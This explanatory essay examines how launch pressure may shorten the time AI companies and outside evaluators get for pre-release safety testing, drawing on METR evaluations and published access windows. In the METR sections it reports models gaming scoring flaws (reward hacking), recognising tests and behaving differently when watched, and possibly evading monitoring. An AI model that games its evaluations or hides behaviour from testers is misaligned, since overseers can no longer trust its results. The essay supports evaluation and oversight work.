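# How competitive pressure distorts AI companies' estimates of the time and cost of safety work

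## What is being estimated before a model is released?

Safety work on an AI model is the testing and engineering a company does to find out whether the model could cause serious harm and to make that harm less likely. Testers check whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it misleads its users, and whether its safeguards hold when people try to get around them. This work takes time, skilled staff and computing power, and the company has to decide in advance how much of each to set aside. Because a company may lose customers to rivals that launch earlier, competitive pressure could distort its forecast of how much safety work a model needs.

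### From training run to release

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict text from a very large collection of documents. They then train it further on examples of good answers and with rewards for good behaviour. Along the way they save copies of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots, and the company plans to release the final one.

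OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. In internal deployment, the company's own staff and systems use a model, often before the public can. A model has to pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞. During research the model runs in an isolated environment. Once staff use it for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so the first risky step comes well before the public launch. Some models are never launched publicly. Anthropic, for example, decided against general release of its Claude Mythos Preview and gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

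Safety work happens all along this path. Dangerous-capability tests measure the worst a model could help someone do. They depend on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to draw out the most a model can do. Many of these tests can start before training ends. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the document published with a model to describe its tests and safeguards, that it tests several snapshots and bases its final judgment on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. The biologists and chemists who probed that model for weapons risks generally used an earlier snapshot without the usual refusals, while automated tests for the more serious of two biological thresholds ran on the final version. A delay in the final version would therefore have held up the automated tests far more than the experts'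 work.

The version of a model that gets tested varies between companies and even between models from the same company. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports results from the final checkpoint unless it states otherwise, but outside testers had an early snapshot for testing the model's refusals. All the results in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) come from a near-final checkpoint. Testing late in training gives a truer picture of what the public will use, but it also makes the tests more vulnerable to training delays.

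Red teaming, in which people attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses, can also begin early. OpenAI reports in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside red teamers worked for several months on snapshots from different stages of GPT-4o's training before its launch in 2024. Tests of the finished safeguards come later. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI rechecks the robustness of its most advanced models with an automated attack system before a public release.

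An alignment assessment checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, including when it has a chance to do otherwise. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the company's methods: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which someone deliberately looks for bad behaviour. Part of this work now happens before internal deployment, and the rest happens while the model is in use. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it let staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely as an agent, a detail that the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* singles out as overlooked. The model's most worrying behaviours surfaced only in later, monitored internal use, according to hugobowne's summary of its system card, in *Section 4a*. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of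 long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in a model for long-running tasks that the company's tests had missed and that led it to pause internal access. Internal use is therefore part of the assessment, and a time estimate that leaves it out is too short.

The estimate also covers review by external evaluators, who are testers from outside the company, such as the research groups METR and Apollo Research or the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways of using outsiders: they run their own tests, often on early checkpoints; they review the company's methods; or they try the model on tasks from their own field and score how much it helps. OpenAI chose a review of methods for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, because few outsiders had the equipment to repeat its experiments. That review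 took several weeks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would supply embedded evaluators, who have continuing access inside the company, similar to an employee's.

The time that outsiders most often complain about is the evaluation window, the calendar time between testers' first access to a model and the decision or release their results are meant to inform. This window covers only part of the work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that most companies' safety frameworks, the published policies on which tests and safeguards their models need at different levels of capability, provide for evaluations during training and after deployment as well as before it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for starting earlier still,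 by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* warns that access seven days before a launch does not mean seven days of evaluation, and that the checkpoint under test may differ from the model the public gets.

### Who picks the date and who signs off

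A company's leadership usually chooses the launch date, considering customers, computing capacity and competitors. Governments sometimes influence the decision. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval for each customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

The people who run the tests are the natural ones to estimate how long testing takes. OpenAI's December 2025 advertisement for a head of preparedness included running capability evaluations and setting risk thresholds among the duties (SiliconANGLE, 2025). External evaluators can estimate their own part of the job, but the company decides when their access begins. Evaluators also differ in how much they depend on the company for money. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, whatever they find. METR takes no payment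 for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, though it accepts free access and computing credit from companies.

Approval is another separate job. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026. The advisory group and the committee still had a role in the process the company described in November. The committee can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's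 nonprofit oversight.

An earlier version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model was far enough below a danger threshold. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic's public mission, has also been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports, according to the policy's change log. Those reports cover all of Anthropic's models and do not come out with every launch, so an outside review need not happen before a particular model is released.

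At OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the launch can also overrule the safety recommendation, and they may already have a release date in mind when they receive the testers' estimate.

### Estimates, targets and commitments

Much of software engineers' vocabulary for this situation comes from Steve McConnell, whose *Software Estimation* appeared in 2006. In an interview with King, *Demystifying software estimation*, McConnell defines an estimate as an analytical assessment of how long a project will take or what it will cost. A target is an outcome someone wants, such as having the product ready for a trade show, and it "doesn't have to be grounded in what's possible". A commitment is a promise to deliver. Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2019) teach their software engineering students McConnell's point that a commitment need not equal the estimate.

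"We expect these tests to take 30 days" is an estimate, "we want to launch on March 1" is a target, and "outside testers will have 20 working days" is a commitment. A company can honestly hold all three at once, but problems start when a target is treated as an estimate. In O'Reilly's *Appendix C. Software Estimation Tips*, McConnell advises anyone asked for an estimate to find out first whether they are really being asked for a way to hit a target. He argues, in a passage that appears in 97 Things Every X Should Know's *Learn to Estimate*, that an estimate is useful mainly because it can show that a target is unrealistic. A figure worked out backwards from the target cannot show this.

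McConnell recommends asking managers whether they would rather take on more risk to meet the target or reduce the risk and perhaps miss it. This works well enough for ordinary software because the company bears most of the loss if things go wrong. But if a model could help someone make a weapon, much of the loss would fall on people who had no part in the decision, so the managers' preference does not settle how much testing is enough.

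A company may also openly decide to do less. Anthropic states in its system card that for models that do not push the frontier, it may leave out some laborious studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. Whether or not that decision is right, the company is reducing the scope of its testing, not claiming that a long study can be finished quickly. Outsiders will often struggle to tell such a decision from a cut made to meet a deadline, since both leave the same gap in the list of tests. The two are easier to tell apart if the company gave its reason before it knew how much time it would have.

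Distortion here means the gap between the figure a company states and the figure an informed forecaster with no stake in the launch would give for the same work. If the company says a set of tests needs 12 days and such a forecaster would say 30, the distortion is 18 days. If the company says the tests need 30 days but chooses to run only 12 days' worth, its estimate is not distorted, even if that choice is reckless. There is also no distortion if both say 30 days and the work then takes 40, because an honest forecast can be wrong. The same definition applies to money and computing power. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. If a plan had allowed 5% for it when a disinterested engineer would have allowed 20%, the distortion would have been 15 percentage points.

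Nobody can directly observe the estimate a disinterested forecaster would give, so one has to approximate it from records of how long similar work took or from the judgment of people who know the tests and gain nothing from the launch.

### The leftover window

The testing window can also be short without anyone having estimated how long testing will take. For example, a company might plan to have its final checkpoint on day 0 and launch on day 30, which leaves 30 days for testing. If training problems delay the checkpoint until day 18 and the launch date stays the same, only 12 days remain.

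The testers have lost 60% of their time to a delay they did not cause. If training was planned to take 180 days, it overran by only 10%, but testing comes last, so the whole delay is taken out of a much shorter period. The loss of actual testing time may be even greater, because some tasks take the same time however short the period is. If testers need four days to set up their tools and two to write up results, the plan gave them 24 days of actual testing and they now have six, a cut of 75%.

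The company can delay the launch to day 48 and keep the full 30 days of testing. It can also start testing earlier. If testers did 10 days' worth of work on an earlier checkpoint, 20 days' worth would remain for the 12-day window, and the shortfall would be eight days instead of 18. Or the company can add testers. Four testers over 30 days provide 120 working days, and ten testers could in principle provide the same in 12 if the work can be divided evenly among them. Adding testers doesn't help with a test that needs one long uninterrupted run or a scarce expert. If the company does none of these things, it has to drop tests or finish them after the launch.

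A company can truthfully say that it has 12 days left to test a model, but if it says that testing the model takes 12 days, it is presenting its deadline as an estimate of the work, and that estimate is wrong.

### Two hypotheses

The window for safety work before a release is need-driven if the company bases its length on how long the work needs, and date-driven if its length is whatever time remains before a chosen release date. We would expect a company to respond differently to changed circumstances depending on which kind of window it has.

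| Change in circumstances | If need sets the window | If the date sets the window |
|---|---|---|
| The model has new capabilities that call for new tests | The window grows | The window stays the same unless the launch moves for some other reason |
| The final checkpoint arrives late | The launch moves back | The window shrinks |
| A rival is about to launch | The window stays the same | The launch moves forward and the window shrinks |
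| Tests are unfinished when the launch date arrives | The launch waits | The company cuts the tests or postpones them until after release |

A short window between the final checkpoint and release is weak evidence by itself that competition rushed the testing. A model that differs only slightly from its predecessor needs less testing, automated tests run faster than expert panels, and the window excludes work done on earlier checkpoints. These factors would produce short windows even at a company that scheduled testing only according to need. Whether the window shrinks after a training delay or a rival's launch is better evidence, because neither event changes how much testing the model needs.

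Companies may well mix the two, testing for as long as the work needs unless the launch date comes first. The testing window is then the smaller of the days needed and the days left. If testing needs 30 days and 40 are left, such a company looks the same as one that would move the launch to finish testing. The two behave differently only when time runs short, for example when 12 days are left, so those are the releases to compare.

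The release date may also change the estimate itself. An honest forecaster may drift towards a number already in view, which psychologists call anchoring, or someone may deliberately distort the figure to win approval, which is strategic misrepresentation. The testing plan would then list 12 days as the time needed, the testers would finish on time, and the record would not show that the release date had determined the length of the testing window.

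## How long does safety testing take when the work sets the pace?

Whether 12 days is enough to test a model depends on what the testers have to do. Published durations are an imperfect guide because many come from evaluations that had to finish around a launch, so an evaluation that took ten days may have needed thirty. A better way to estimate the time is to break the work into steps and work out which ones have to wait for others.

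### One evaluation, step by step

METR kept an unusually detailed diary of its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It wanted to know whether this model, or any OpenAI might build in the following six months, could speed up AI research more than tenfold or keep itself running without human help. Its main tool was a set of 170 tasks, mostly in software, each with an estimate of how long it takes a skilled person. METR uses a model's successes and failures on these tasks to calculate its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts.

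The first step is access and setup. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4 and a version that showed the model's reasoning a day later. It also sent OpenAI a list of questions, such as whether training had given the model a reason to hide its reasoning, and waited until November 10 for the most important answers. Testers also have to connect the model to a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) estimates that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before the team built shared software that reduced it to hours.

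After the first runs, someone has to read the transcripts. METR had another model, GPT-5, search 385 runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of solving the task. GPT-5 flagged 27, and METR's staff read those and confirmed 14. Counting the 14 as failures cut the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

Tasks can also be broken. METR read failed runs and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the model did not have. Excluding them raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The next step is elicitation, for which METR tried two alternative scaffolds. Both seemed to do worse than its own.

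Evaluations may also need to be rerun. METR received a second checkpoint on November 7 and learned on November 11 that it was the final one. The next day, METR heard that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It collected nearly all its results for the final checkpoint after this warning and sent OpenAI a draft report on November 14. METR published the report on November 19, after OpenAI had reviewed the text for confidential information. METR describes the whole evaluation as taking two weeks.

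A team starting with new tasks would have needed longer. METR already had its tasks, its scaffold and an assessment of GPT-5 to compare against, and it found the broken tasks by reading runs from an earlier checkpoint. Even so, a fault on OpenAI's side made much of the first week's work obsolete.

### What more computers can speed up

Running the tests is the easiest step to shorten. *CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce published research, has 270 tasks with a limit of two hours each. Running them one after another could take more than 20 days, but running them all at once took a little over two hours. Adding more machines can't reduce the total below the time the longest task takes.

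Tests often don't speed up in proportion to the number of machines running them. *UI-Evol* (2025) reports that a ten-hour test of computer use still took 2.5 hours when spread across 30 machines. If part of the original ten hours is fixed and the rest divides evenly among the machines, the fixed part is about 2.2 hours. Thirty machines made the test four times faster, and on this simple model even a thousand would make it less than five times faster.

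Some safety questions take many test runs to answer. Suppose testers want to know how often a model sabotages its user's work, and they see no sabotage in *n* independent trials. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence. For small rates this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean trials, the testers can exclude rates above about 1 in 100. To exclude rates above 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 clean trials.

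At ten minutes each, those trials would take one machine 208 days. But no trial depends on the result of another, so 1,000 machines could finish in five hours. Reading the transcripts would take longer. If an automated monitor flagged about 7% of them, the same share as in METR's search for cheating, people would have some 2,100 to check. At ten minutes each, that is 350 hours of work, or around nine weeks for one person and four to five days for ten.

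The bound also applies only to the situations in the trials, so running one scenario 30,000 times gives little evidence about the next. Suppose the testers read the transcripts and realise that the model behaved well because the scenario was obviously artificial. They have to rewrite it, run it again and read the new results before they know what to change next. If each round of testing, inspecting and redesigning takes the team four days, five rounds take 20 days however many machines there are. More staff can share the reading, but they can't begin the third redesign before they know how the second one went.

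Automating tests also doesn't prevent mistakes that testers notice late. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts at tasks across nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. When they analysed the logs afterwards, they found that one scaffold had been leaking data the models should not have seen. They had to throw out the results from that scaffold, though they had already paid for the runs.

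### Trials with people

The slowest tests measure how much a model helps a person. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. One task required participants to keep cells healthy through three consecutive transfers to fresh containers. More computers would not speed this up much, because the cells have to grow between transfers.

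Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. But the AI group succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner and tended to get further through the individual steps. If the trial had stopped after a few weeks, researchers might have mistaken this faster progress for a greater ability to finish. Even after eight weeks, the result was quite uncertain because so few people in either group had finished.

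Preparation took much longer than the sessions. In a post about lessons from the trial, METR (2026) reports that four people worked on it full-time for over a year, designing and piloting tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting participants. It cost $1.9 million. The post's author, who helped run the trial, thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money and expects later trials to be quicker. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. Four new frontier models launched while the trial was running.

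Computer-based trials are faster. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. With enough participants, a company could run a similar trial in a few weeks. But the laboratory trial found that AI gave no comparable advantage in completing the work. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different tasks, but a company can't assume that a quick trial will produce the same result as a slow one.

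No company could run a full laboratory trial between finishing each model and launching it. METR's post instead suggests running such trials about twice a year, separately from launches, and using the results to check the faster tests that companies run on every model. This would work only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a release, which it can't do if it has published the model's weights for anyone to download.

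### What testers could not finish

A launch can cut an evaluation short, so what testers say they left undone is often more informative than how many days they worked. In the time it had in 2024, METR could not confidently put an upper limit on the abilities of OpenAI's o1 models. Small improvements to the scaffold had raised scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, which suggests that another round or two would have changed the result. The American and British government institutes that tested o1 also called their findings preliminary and their assessment partial, though they did not attribute this to time alone (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

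METR was more positive about the 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. Its *Progress Report* (2025) calls the evaluation a big step forward because an AI reviewer could search the model's reasoning and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model's training. The report also warns that extending the approach to more capable models will take considerable work.

The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lists several gaps. METR did not manage a fully fair comparison of scaffolds, for what it calls infrastructure reasons. It checked only 81 transcripts, drawn from several kinds of test and two checkpoints, for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and found none. It hoped to examine the reasoning in all its main runs in future. Even if we treat the 81 as independent trials and assume that METR would have caught every case, the true rate could still be nearly 4% by the 3/*n* rule.

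METR still concluded that the model was low-risk, and its reasoning is a good argument against demanding a month for every evaluation. Even after METR counted every cheat as a success and removed the seven broken tasks, the time horizon came to about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR did not expect OpenAI's models to pass 20 hours within six months, and it considered even 20 hours too low for the dangers it was studying. A rough measurement can be enough when a model is that far from a threshold, but a model close to the threshold needs a more precise one, which takes longer.

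When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. The model's time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures robust, and relied on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model could not fully automate AI research. More time might have let METR repair the tasks and run them again, but it would not have solved every problem, since METR also says that checking whether a model has learned to evade a company's monitoring requires deep access to internal systems.

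Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) make a more general estimate in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They write that with one to three weeks of access, external evaluators can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, using basic prompts and existing tests. Evaluators usually can't design new methods, build scaffolds for the particular model or rerun failed tests in that time. Longer access allows this work and gives more reliable results, but it takes up the company's staff and can delay a launch. The model may also change so much in the meantime that the tested version no longer resembles the released one.

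Charnock and colleagues based these categories on published evaluations, earlier research and conversations with experts, and did not time the individual steps. They also assume that the number of testers stays the same, so more days always mean more expert hours. METR's diary suggests they are slightly too pessimistic about well-prepared teams, because METR reran its main tests within its two weeks. Their estimate is more convincing for evaluators who have to build something new, where it is consistent with the five-round example.

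### Has the need fallen or risen?

Automation has made some of this work much quicker. Anthropic used Bloom, a tool that generates many test scenarios for a chosen behaviour, to produce four sets of tests in "only a few days", including one for sabotage during long tasks and one for self-preservation. AI reviewers can read far more transcripts than people can. Once a company has good tests, it can run them on every checkpoint, and a small update to a model it has already studied may need little other testing.

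Judging whether a test measures the right thing is harder to automate. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested coding assistants on designing evaluations for AI agents and attributes their failures to a mismatch between writing code and the specialised reasoning that test design needs. Newer assistants may well do better, but someone would still have to check their tests. A company that uses a model to test its successor also has to consider whether to trust that model.

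Grading may also become slower. Graders for the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests AI on freelance projects, had 20 to 30 minutes per project. That was generally enough because the AI's work often had glaring errors, but the researchers expect grading to take longer as the work improves. Longer tasks also raise the minimum time for a run and are expensive to create. In late 2025, METR had very few tasks that would take a skilled person more than 20 hours, and measuring how long a person needs for one can take days.

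Testers have more work to do when models recognise tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that this awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. Removing it made covert harmful behaviour more common, so a good result from a model that knows it is being tested may be misleading. Testers then have to make the scenarios more realistic, or examine and alter the model's internal workings, and repeat the test. Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which would benefit if companies gave evaluators more access, but METR's results suggest a similar problem. Counting cheats as successes raised the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about 40%. Seven months later, it raised that of GPT-5.6 Sol at least 23-fold, so the estimate depended mainly on how cheating runs were counted.

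Testing earlier checkpoints shortens the testing period just before a launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late to address the risks of internal use. But starting earlier does not reduce the total work, and testing a model throughout training probably adds to it.

Automation has therefore reduced the time needed to repeat a known test on a familiar kind of model. For a substantially more capable model, understanding the tests may take up the time saved on running them. The durations below are illustrative and combine published figures with plausible assumptions about the steps that have no published figures.

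| Question | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Has a small update made the model more dangerous on existing tests? | 1 day of setup, 1 of runs, 3 of reading, 3 of repairs and reruns, 2 of writing | 10 working days |
| How does a much more capable model behave when the old tests no longer work well? | 5 days of setup, five rounds of 4 days, 5 of analysis and writing | 30 working days |
| Does the model help beginners in a laboratory, if a trained team and tested tasks are ready? | 8 weeks of sessions, plus recruitment and analysis | At least 3 months |

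These figures cover testing only. If the tests reveal a serious problem, the company also needs time to fix it. METR estimates in its post that recent filters against weapons-related questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop.

A company can do some of the middle case's 30 days of work before the final checkpoint. If its testers finish the setup and three of the five rounds on earlier versions of the model, the remaining two rounds and the final analysis take 13 working days. External evaluators who first see the model at the final checkpoint have to do all 30 days of work after it.

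## How much time have testers been given?

Most outside testers whose dates are public have had a new model for between three working days and four weeks. On the estimate above, testing a small update should take about 10 working days, while testing a much more capable model that the old tests no longer suit could take 30. Four weeks, or 20 working days, is plenty for the small update but too short for the more capable model, and three days is too short for either. Companies rarely publish their original planned launch dates, so it is harder to tell whether release dates caused the short testing periods.

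### The published dates

The fullest list is miclchen's, which covers models released up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the entries need checking against the original documents. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max entry matches METR's diary, and the GPT-5.5 entry matches the report by SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks. Most of the other rows below rely on passages that miclchen quotes from system cards and evaluators' reports.

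Three rows come from other sources. Charnock and colleagues give the figure for Claude Sonnet 4. The Financial Times reported the six months for GPT-4, as relayed in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, and the lack of a British test before release for Claude Mythos 5.1, as relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A dash means these sources give no clear answer.

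| Model | Release | Tester | First access | Time with the model | Final version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruiting began August 2022 | Up to 6 months | — |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside testers | — | "A number of weeks" | — |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | Outside red teamers | Early March 2024 | About 10 weeks before release | Several versions |
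| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | METR | September 3 | 6 days | — |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | — | 7 days | No, an earlier one |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | — | 15 days or 3 weeks | — |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Outside evaluators | — | 1 week | — |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | METR | July 10 | 3 weeks of work in a 4-week window | — |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | September 22 | 7 days at most | No, an early one |
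| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | November 4 | 2 weeks | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | November 13 | 8 days | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | — | 3 working days | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | Apollo Research | January 24 | Less than 12 days | Two versions |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | April 2 | 8 days | No, slightly different |
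| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR | — | — | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | None before release | None | No |

Some of these figures count the days a tester could use the model, which may be fewer than the days in the evaluation window. SecureBio lost access to GPT-5.5 on April 9. OpenAI's system card for the model cites a page that OpenAI consulted on April 23, so the company had at least two weeks to consider SecureBio's results before it finished the card. The British institute's eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 also ended a few days before the launch. A gap like this gives a company some time to fix problems before launch.

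For later releases in 2026, it is easier to find out who tested a model than how long they had. METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the British institute ran cyberattack simulations on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the institute and Apollo Research both tested OpenAI's latest flagship, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists the versions METR received, including one without the usual safeguards, but not the dates it received them.

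Selective disclosure could bias the list in either direction. miclchen included only models with a published testing time, and a company has more reason to publish a long testing time than a short one. But evaluators tend to mention time when they had too little of it, as when METR wrote that it had done its work on o3 in "only three weeks". Evaluators also cannot always publish what they like. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

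The list also leaves out most of the testing, because companies' own staff can test a model throughout its training. OpenAI states that it tested GPT-5.6's safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release, and that its automated search for ways around them used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip. That figure doesn't show how many days OpenAI allowed, since the equivalent of 1,000 such chips would need 29 days for the search and the equivalent of 10,000 would need three.

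### From six months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its safety staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week. Testers of GPT-4 had up to six months, and one person familiar with that process said the tests revealed dangerous capabilities only after two months.

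The newspaper's sources blamed competition, saying OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Someone involved in testing o3, which was about to launch, said testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less, and that greater demand now made the company want the model out sooner. The tester called this "a recipe for disaster".

They also complained about what OpenAI was testing. To find out whether a determined user could turn a model into a biological weapons assistant, a company can train the model further on specialised data and measure how much it improves. This requires custom datasets and outside experts. OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The safety report for o3-mini gave a result for GPT-4o after such training but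 none for newer models. A former technical employee also objected to testing checkpoints that the company would later change.

OpenAI replied that automating some of its tests had allowed it to shorten them, and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that there was no standard requirement to do the extra training and that it documented its methods openly.

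Automation can reasonably explain why existing tests run faster. It doesn't explain why OpenAI had stopped training its newest models to bring out dangerous skills as part of testing, because that work depends on datasets and experts. OpenAI may have had good reasons for dropping it. If so, OpenAI reduced the scope of its testing, and the shorter time isn't evidence that anyone underestimated the work.

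At least one group had longer than the "days" the report described. METR had access to o3 for 15 days according to OpenAI, or three weeks according to METR, and even three weeks is only about an eighth of six months. The report could still be accurate if OpenAI gave different groups access at different times.

But GPT-4 may be a misleading baseline. OpenAI began recruiting experts in August 2022 to probe the model and give general feedback, and nobody had a ready set of tests for a system like it. Six months of people exploring a new kind of model may include less testing than two weeks of prepared tests on many machines. GPT-4's testers took two months to find dangerous capabilities. Once testers know what to look for, they can check the next model for it in days, which supports a shorter testing period. But if the next model has a new kind of dangerous ability, they have to discover that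 too, and GPT-4's testers would not have made their discovery in two weeks.

### GPT-4o and the party

The Washington Post published a similar account of GPT-4o in July 2024. As Windows Central retells it, OpenAI rushed the launch and left its safety team little time to test the model. The company had sent invitations to a launch party before the team ran its tests. One source said, "We basically failed at the process."

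OpenAI's system card describes a much longer effort, in which outside red teamers worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. That gave them about ten weeks before the launch on May 13. Both accounts could be true, because the red teamers started on early snapshots of the model, while the safety team complained about tests just before the launch.

The party is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies plan launches in advance. The invitations show that OpenAI had a target date before it had the results, but a target date only distorts testing if the company refuses to move it when testers need longer. The staff's complaint about too little time matters more, because it came from people who knew the work.

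Red teaming also continued for about six weeks after the launch. This looks like postponed work, since a company that waits for its tests would normally finish them before launching. But some of it may have covered features that OpenAI had not yet released, and that testing would have been early.

### Do bigger jumps get more time?

If companies set testing time by how much testing a model needs, testers should get longer with a model that is a bigger step up from the last one. METR's work with OpenAI offers the best comparison because the tester and the company stay the same. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024, seven days with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and at least 15 days with o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. It first got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release.

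In the months around the Financial Times report, METR was getting more time with OpenAI's models. That time then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR considered a small improvement. The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. We would expect less time for a smaller improvement if testing time depended on how much testing a model needed.

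The earlier figures fit less well. The o1 models were the first OpenAI released that were trained to reason at length before answering, yet METR got less time with o1-preview than with the modest update a year later. OpenAI may simply have become more willing to work with outsiders. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that METR's head, Beth Barnes, said OpenAI had given evaluators much more access than usual for GPT-5. She credited this and better testing methods for a more meaningful evaluation.

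Even GPT-5's testing window was only just long enough under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, where at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. There were exactly 20 business days from July 10 to the day before the launch, but METR shared its preliminary results on August 1, after about 16. Microsoft's red team also had several weeks with GPT-5 and used more than 70 experts, but Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so its access is a poor guide to how much time independent testers get.

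Anthropic's testing windows vary less. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The British institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had one week with Opus 4.5 and another with Opus 4.6. Some of these models were larger advances than others, so Anthropic seems to have been offering a standard week. That could reflect need if each tester runs the same tests each time and they take a week. But the British institute got only three working days with Opus 4.6, and it is hard to see why a more capable successor would need less than half as much testing.

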